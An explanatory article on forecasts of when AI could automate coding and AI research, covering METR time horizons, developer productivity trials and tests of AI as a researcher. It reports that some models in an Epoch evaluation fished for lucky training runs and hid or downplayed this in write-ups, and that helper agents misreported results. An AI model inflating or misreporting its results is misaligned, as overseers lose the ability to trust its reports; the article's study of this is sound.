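# When AI could automate coding and AI research, and what a later date would change for safety

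## What is being forecast and why the date matters

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the work of building better AI, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Forecasters try to estimate when AI could do all the software engineering at a leading AI company, and when it could do all the research. Many of them expect AI to improve much faster after those milestones, because AI would then be doing the work that produces AI. If they are right, most of the time available for preparation comes before then.

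The AI Futures Project and METR, both nonprofits, come up constantly in this subject. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to forecast the arrival and effects of advanced AI. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. METR tests AI models and is known mostly for its chart of "time horizons", which tracks the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It also tests public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The two groups are not independent sources of evidence, because the AI Futures Project built its forecasting model around METR's chart and moved its dates sharply in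 November 2026 mainly because of a METR report on the company Anthropic.

### Coding and research taste

AI software is the algorithms and data that turn computing power into a capable model. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides work on it into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation is writing the code for an experiment, running it and monitoring it. Selection is coming up with ideas, deciding which to test, and interpreting the results. Forecasters usually call skill at selection *research taste*.

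Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe a typical month at such a company. Most of the computing power goes into one big training run. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work at small scale get a larger test, and the best eventually go into the big run. The chips rarely sit idle because one team's experiment runs while another team writes code or debates its results.

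Suppose a researcher at this company suspects that a model would learn more if it were trained on the hardest examples last. An engineer has to do the coding, which means writing the program that sorts the examples, starting the runs and finding out why the third one crashed. It takes research taste to decide that this idea should get scarce chips ahead of forty others, and to judge whether a small gain in a small model will also appear in a large one.

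Forecasters treat coding and AI research separately because they expect AI to master coding first. AI has a great deal of code to learn from, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

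The size of the gap between the two skills is a guess, though. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first AI to master coding would already be a top researcher or close to it, because people have a poor record of predicting which skills will be hard for machines. They gave a 55% chance of a gap that better training exercises could close, and a 30% chance of one that would require new science, for instance because a researcher must learn from far less data than an engineer.

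### The milestones

The *AI 2027* forecasts started from a milestone called the *Superhuman Coder* (SC). Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition requires that a company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and that each agent finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A company with 500 researchers would need to run 15,000 agents, each doing in a day what its best engineer does in a month. The scientists would still decide what to try, but they would spend their days managing large teams of agents that carry out their ideas.

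In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched its headline milestone to the *Automated Coder* (AC), which is somewhat easier to reach than the previous one because it no longer requires thirtyfold speed and numbers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test compares a company that has AI coders and no human ones with a company that has human coders and no AI. A real company could reach the milestone and keep its engineers, because people and AI together might still beat either alone. If no engineers turned up one morning at such a company, its researchers could hand their plans to AI agents and get the code at least as fast as human engineers without AI would have delivered it.

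The *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) adds research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. At this company, the AI chooses the week's experiments, interprets the results and decides what goes into the next big training run. The research could continue without human researchers, though they might well stay to supervise.

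The definition of SAR changed in December 2025, so forecast dates from before and after then should be compared with care. In April 2025, a SAR had to match the best human researcher at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the numbers. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, requires a SAR only to match a staff whose researchers are all as good as the company's best, using 1% of the company's computing power, and to qualify as an Automated Coder.

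*Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project means TED-AI when it uses the looser term artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, an AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. There may not be enough chips to automate all of those jobs at once, so the AI only has to be able to handle any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. The company that builds it could use it for legal work, accounting and sales as well as research, and could sell the same service to almost any office in the country.

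The step from SAR to TED-AI is the most disputed on the ladder. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect this step to take a long time often think it depends on things outside AI research, such as how hard it is to collect data in other fields. An AI could be better than any human at machine-learning research and still have had little chance to learn how good negotiators work. If they are right, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is little help in predicting when TED-AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research skill to general ability very rough.

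The last milestone is *superintelligence*, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" using the gap between a typical professional and the best one in a field. A superintelligence would have to exceed the best by twice that gap. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes it as a better physicist than Einstein and a better strategist than Sun Tzu. Directors of a company with such a system could ask it for a plan on any subject and get one better than their own experts could write. Those experts might not be able to tell a good plan from a harmful one, which is a large part of why safety researchers worry about this milestone.

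### The feedback loop

All these milestones matter more than an ordinary advance in office software because they feed a loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. AI that writes code quickly lets a company try more ideas. Some work and go into the next model, which then codes faster and perhaps also picks better experiments, so the model after that arrives sooner. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes the loop this way in his AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Forecasters call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

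One of the two things that slow the loop is that research involves more than writing code. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a Superhuman Coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but estimated that overall software progress would be only about five times faster. Experiments still take time to run, and people still have to discuss what the results mean. So *uplift*, the factor by which staff become more productive, is larger than the resulting speed-up in the *pace of progress*, the rate at which the models themselves improve. Lifland and colleagues therefore treat a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress as much more significant than a 1.7-fold gain in employee output.

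Progress also slows because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each improvement takes more research than the last. For progress to keep accelerating on the same stock of chips, AI has to get better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder, so that each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. Nobody knows whether it will. In simulations that the AI Futures Project ran in December 2025, some runs went from SAR to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration petered out and further progress had to wait for more computing power.

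### Timeline and takeoff

A *timeline* forecast gives the time until a milestone arrives, and a *takeoff* forecast gives the speed of progress afterwards. AI 2027 made the two forecasts separately. For the takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a Superhuman Coder would arrive in March 2027 and estimated how long superintelligence would take from there. Their median was about a year, but their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

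News coverage mostly concerns timelines. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that takeoff is at least as important to predict and gets far less attention. If automated coders arrived in 2027 and superintelligence followed ten years later, governments could watch the change happen and correct their mistakes. If the coders arrived in 2032 and superintelligence followed within six months, governments would have five more years to prepare but would have almost no time to react once the change began.

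The arrival date and the speed of takeoff may also depend on each other, though the direction is unclear. In the December 2025 model, early arrival tended to go with fast takeoff. Kokotajlo was not sure this was right, because a long wait would let companies accumulate vast computing power, and the first AI to cross the threshold could then use all of it.

### How to read a date

A forecast given as a single year may refer to the *mode*, which is the most likely year, or the *median*, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over the following decades, the mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2029. Forecasts of AI milestones tend to have this lopsided shape because an event cannot arrive before today but can always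 take longer than expected. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding, which newer ones have since replaced, gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the one Kokotajlo and colleagues considered most likely for AGI when they published the scenario, and their medians were somewhat later. They explained this in a note added in November 2025, which also said that they did not know when AGI would come. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland said on AXRP that the story's timing had matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that the median moved later before publication. Moving the whole plot by a year or two would have been a lot of work.

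When the group published longer timelines at the end of 2025, The Guardian and several other newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median-based date and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the comparison made the change look bigger. The forecasts have since moved earlier again, and by November 2026 everyone who wrote the group's latest update thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

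Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been unclear about whether their forecast dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI development. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, while some of the authors had been assuming the opposite. The original coding forecast, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, had explicitly assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown. Since August 2026, the group has made all its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how much of a slowdown there might be.

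So "SAR in 2027" is a claim about what engineers could do if governments and companies did not hold them back. A pause next spring would not prove it wrong; it could only delay the actual date beyond the forecast one. Lifland and colleagues want such a delay, and in the same November update they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to *align* a SAR (make sure it has the goals its developers intend), and that using a misaligned SAR to develop its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

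That leaves two questions. The first is when these milestones would arrive if development went ahead at full speed, and how much the evidence can narrow the answer. The second is what difference a later date would make. A delay could come from technical problems being harder than expected or from a decision to hold back. It is far from obvious that the extra years would be equally valuable in both cases, or that anyone would use them to prepare.

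## Trends in the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasts of automated coding rely more heavily on METR's time horizons than on any other measurement. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises METR's benchmark, notes that the AI Futures Project has called it the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Part of the appeal is that most people find a task length, such as four hours, easier to understand than a benchmark score, such as 61%.

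### How METR measures a horizon

METR uses a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases each task's length on how long people take to complete it. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, METR records 3 hours, the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5. If a fourth person gives up, that attempt doesn't count.

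METR then connects a model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on every task. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, such as a program that fools the scorer without doing the job. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon (the formula gives one half when t equals h), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded METR's original results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a b of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would succeed a little over a third of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at around half a minute. METR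 doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly.

A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours is the time a new hire or a freelancer would need, and someone who already knows the project could often do the same work faster.

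### From one hour to 27

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. They wrote that if the trend held for real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month.

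*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's task set from 170 tasks to 228. The horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, but its doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. With the new tasks, the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks are in the set.

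Within weeks, models were also close to the limit of what the new version could measure. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The update of 20 November 2026 added harder and longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after version 1.1, had also put growth at about tenfold a year, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a sizeable part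 of their computing budgets. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

The figures of 12 hours in February and 27 hours in November are not a reliable basis for concluding that doubling now takes about eight months, because they come from different sets of tasks and the first was very imprecise.

### How far off the numbers could be

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to build and to time. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. This leaves little data for measuring capable models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once, and four of them reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings, or 13 months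 of progress at the November rate.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more when a model solves nearly all the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even where it rests on a couple of human attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those lengths through to the final results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

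If METR's professionals had all taken twice as long as they should have, every task would look twice as long and every horizon would double, but the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's would stay the same. A 2.3-fold error is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would shift the date of any given horizon by only about four months.

An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If so, it has underestimated the length of long tasks relative to short ones, and horizons have been growing faster than its chart implies. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

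Doublings in task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do the two-minute tasks can nearly do the half-hour ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

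Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may come from models crossing this easy stretch. On METR's figures, horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or three and a half doublings in nine months. The next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, brought only about two and a half. But horizons were above the easy stretch for that whole second period and still doubled every three to four months, so the easy tasks don't fully explain the fast pace.

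The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% ones. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and b, so it can't fit the top and the bottom of the range separately. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model improved on very hard tasks. The new successes flatten the whole curve, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

### Tidy tasks and real work

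A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and they don't require consulting a colleague or guessing what a manager meant. METR partly agrees. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. Automatically scored tasks also suit reinforcement learning, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, so companies can train AI directly to succeed at them.

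In response, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared benchmarks from other fields and found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting points. The critic in Transformer objected that many of those benchmarks also use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of them. Because the benchmarks share these flaws, their similar results don't count as independent confirmations. This is a fair objection to how much the comparison proves, but it isn't evidence that progress on messy work is slow.

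In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% success, benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times the task length OpenAI saw in its internal work and 41 times what Google saw. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the benchmark estimates from a general capability score, not from METR's own tests of those models. Critics have also objected that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible.

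Forecasts depend most on whether the gap between the benchmark and real work stays the same size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap held steady, real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half at METR's current rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the benchmark trend a poor guide to when AI could take over real engineering.

### Tasks that need judgment

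METR's November update also includes tasks that no program can score. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of what AI can do (evaluations), and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models still did better than older ones. METR rated the performance of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that the staff would want to run.

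Evaluation design is a reasonable sample of research work because feedback comes slowly. Suppose a model proposes a test of whether AI can spot errors in scientific papers. The program runs and the scores look sensible, but it takes weeks of use before somebody notices that models do well by recognising papers that journals have retracted. An experienced researcher might have foreseen this, but a model that learned from automatic tests has had much less practice at anticipating such problems.

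Models also performed worse than humans at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) tested this sort of skill when it evaluated Opus 5.5 in September. It used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a data set from a team at the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the set contains 560 statements of a position and 1,461 arguments against them, in fields such as decision theory and AI safety. Experts supplied 2,140 ratings of the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings rise and fall with theirs. The experts may disagree about which position is right but still agree that an argument is bad. Safety researchers need this skill when no experiment can settle whether a plan for controlling a more capable AI would work.

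Consistent with these results, Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that capabilities in other areas may not have accelerated as much. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the MIT Technology Review report, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Moving from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in a year is real progress in judgment, but two points on a verbal scale are not enough to compute a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, the 3.6-month figure is evidence about the Automated Coder much more than about the Superhuman AI Researcher.

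### Turning a horizon into a date

Suppose that automating all of a company's coding requires an AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach that level 22 months after November 2026, in autumn 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take 43 months, until mid-2030.

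The calculation is easy to redo for other targets:

| Horizon required, at 50% success | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | 1.6 | 6 months (May 2027) | 11 months (October 2027) |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 9.5 | 34 months (autumn 2029) | 67 months (mid-2032) |

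None of these dates is a forecast, because nobody knows which row is right. Cotra, who works at METR and wrote after a forecast for 2026 had proved too cautious, gives a reason to take the top row seriously. Five people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a team can plan a month-long project and divide it into pieces, and most projects that take years are collections of much shorter jobs. If that is true of nearly all software, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage a project of any size by handing out the pieces to copies of itself.

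Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on large projects benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that the written plan leaves out, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might itself take two months. Still, AI agents are cheap enough, and persistent enough at tedious work, to keep far more detailed records than any human team would.

The required success rate is just as unsettled. A company that replaced its engineers with AI would be unlikely to accept failure on half of its projects. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still holds, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about two and a half doublings, or nine months at the faster rate. But people fail at long projects too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that using the same success rate at every task length understates progress towards human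 level, and that AI should instead be compared with how often people succeed at tasks of each length. Under that standard, AI doesn't need to reach a fixed horizon. The paper's estimate of when AI would match people on METR's kind of software task moved from early 2026 to late 2026 with a stronger set of human results.

The pace may not stay constant either. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the version 1.1 data. All four fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts, so past horizons alone can't show whether each doubling will come faster than the one before, as some forecasting models assume.

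METR doesn't infer automation from a time horizon. In September 2026, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based the first judgment mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, together with what Anthropic's staff had told it. METR later examined the company's internal evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

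## Controlled tests of AI as coder and researcher

Several groups have directly tested how much faster developers work with AI, and whether AI could take a research project from an open question to a useful answer. Time horizons don't show either of these. In some experiments, developers do their normal work with and without AI. In others, an AI agent gets a research problem, a budget and a deadline, and people judge what it produces.

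### Developers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

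Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise use AI on the tasks that suit it best, and the comparison would partly reflect differences between tasks. These developers also knew their code very well already, so they had less to gain from AI than newcomers would have had.

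The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been tiny, and the models had time horizons of an hour or less. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that newer models already needed far less guidance and that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The evidence about self-assessment is still useful. Even the smallest slowdown in the interval is 22 percentage points away from the developers' own estimate, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which AI companies' staff estimate their own speed-up.

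### The tasks missing from the follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

An 18% cut is an uplift of about 1.2x (1/0.82), and a 4% cut is about 1.04x. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

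METR thinks both numbers are too low because of a *selection effect*, meaning that the tasks and people in the trial differed from those outside it in a way that hid some of AI's benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others refused to join because they would have to do about half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition.

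Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and cuts the other two to an hour each. The whole list then takes 78 hours instead of 100, an uplift of about 1.3x. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, METR sees only the other eight and measures an uplift of 1.05x.

There were smaller problems too. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which makes it unclear how many hours to count. Others said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI.

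METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, who are most like the staff of an AI company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the true acceleration was likely larger than its raw data suggest and that the method has become unreliable. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound, according to Lifland and colleagues. That figure is so close to no effect that it doesn't narrow the forecasts much.

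The problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR could pay more for shorter and more intensive experiments. It could also have each developer work only with AI or only without it, but then even more of them might refuse, and it would need more people to detect an effect. Or it could set everyone the same task, as in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), where programmers raced to write a small web server with or without GitHub Copilot. That design prevents developers from holding back their favourite tasks, but it loses the main attraction of METR's trial, which was that developers were doing their real jobs.

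### Inventing a training method

Other experiments test whether AI can do the research itself, without human developers. In October 2026, Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the technique the model had to match, a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

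Reinforcement learning on code usually gives a model only one score per attempt, such as a pass or a fail, so it takes many attempts to learn which choices caused the failures. A failed program often also produces an error message that describes what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a method for turning that text into much more detailed feedback without a stronger model as a teacher.

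Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain that SDPO had brought, but it also slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% once Epoch compared results after equal training time and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15% seemed to come from existing methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's longer report of the same name (2026).

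Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in the write-up. Sol's write-up left its reruns out. A company that used such a researcher would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time it had hoped to save.

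Newer models came out before Epoch finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Epoch gave it the text of the original paper, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

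These results come from a single paper, and the choice of paper favors human researchers. SDPO was published because its idea worked, while the many human ideas that failed that year never became targets. A fairer comparison would give several good researchers the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours and count how many found anything as useful, since some would surely find nothing.

### Handing over a research question

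Real research often has no score to beat, so earlier attempts to test AI on complete projects mostly relied on peer review. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a group of AI agents try to write four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed partway through, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

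An acceptance like that is hard to interpret. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit dozens of AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave them to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the original authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it can handle. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for model usage, and further credits for experiments.

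The AI did all the engineering except for one bug in its supporting software, which people had to fix. It repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the eleven team collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected it to get stuck on errors. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent began with sensible ideas, close to those the human researchers had first tried, but abandoned them after small tests that couldn't have settled the matter. On the second question, it ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than four days left but never tried a fundamentally different approach, and it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the human paper, called this "a huge leap". Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent,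 so a bigger budget for using the model would probably not have helped.

AI reviewers also read the agent's work and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agent's own reviewer didn't accept a draft in any of about 15 rounds, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can produce good research, companies could use its verdicts as a reward in training, and its weakness at producing research might disappear quickly. But the reviewers saw only two papers, both bad, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

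In a repeat of the second question, GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways, although it found and used realistic data, whereas Opus had mostly made its own. Sol also had the opposite budget problem, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

Neither run showed the kind of score-fishing that Epoch saw, possibly because the agent had no single score to raise. The agent dropped its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and it caught five cases where its helper agents had made up or misreported results.

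The rejections are somewhat weaker evidence than they would otherwise be, for several reasons. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The test also included only two papers. The collaborators' median guess had been a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. If that was the true chance for each paper, both would still be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The scores are stronger evidence than the rejections, because neither paper came close to being accepted.

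### Tests of research taste

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test from P-Zero Research published in October 2026, at first seems to support the opposite conclusion. It is meant to measure research taste separately from coding. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results for eight open-ended problems from AI research, while a second AI, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. P-Zero recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used their best attempt on each problem as the standard to beat.

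Taste here means getting more from each experiment. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs about 17, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.3x. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, achieved that multiplier at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15x to 4.37x, because there were so few problems, but all of it is above the human standard.

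The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores did not accelerate and kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold because progress on a research problem usually slows down as the work goes on. For example, a model might match the expert's score of 70 after 17 of its 40 hours, saving more than half of the chip time, but reach only 73 by the end.

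The multiplier is appealing for forecasting because it has the same effect as adding chips. A company whose AI needs half as much computing power per discovery can run twice as many useful experiments. But final scores are improving more slowly, so the models may be reaching familiar kinds of answers faster without finding much better ones.

TasteVal also supplies the research problem and a score to improve. Sherburn's definition of research taste includes choosing interesting problems, but the test covers only what comes after that choice. This may be why Opus 5.5 did so well on it when Opus 4.8 had failed in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. But Opus 5.5 is also a newer model, and the two experiments can't separate these explanations.

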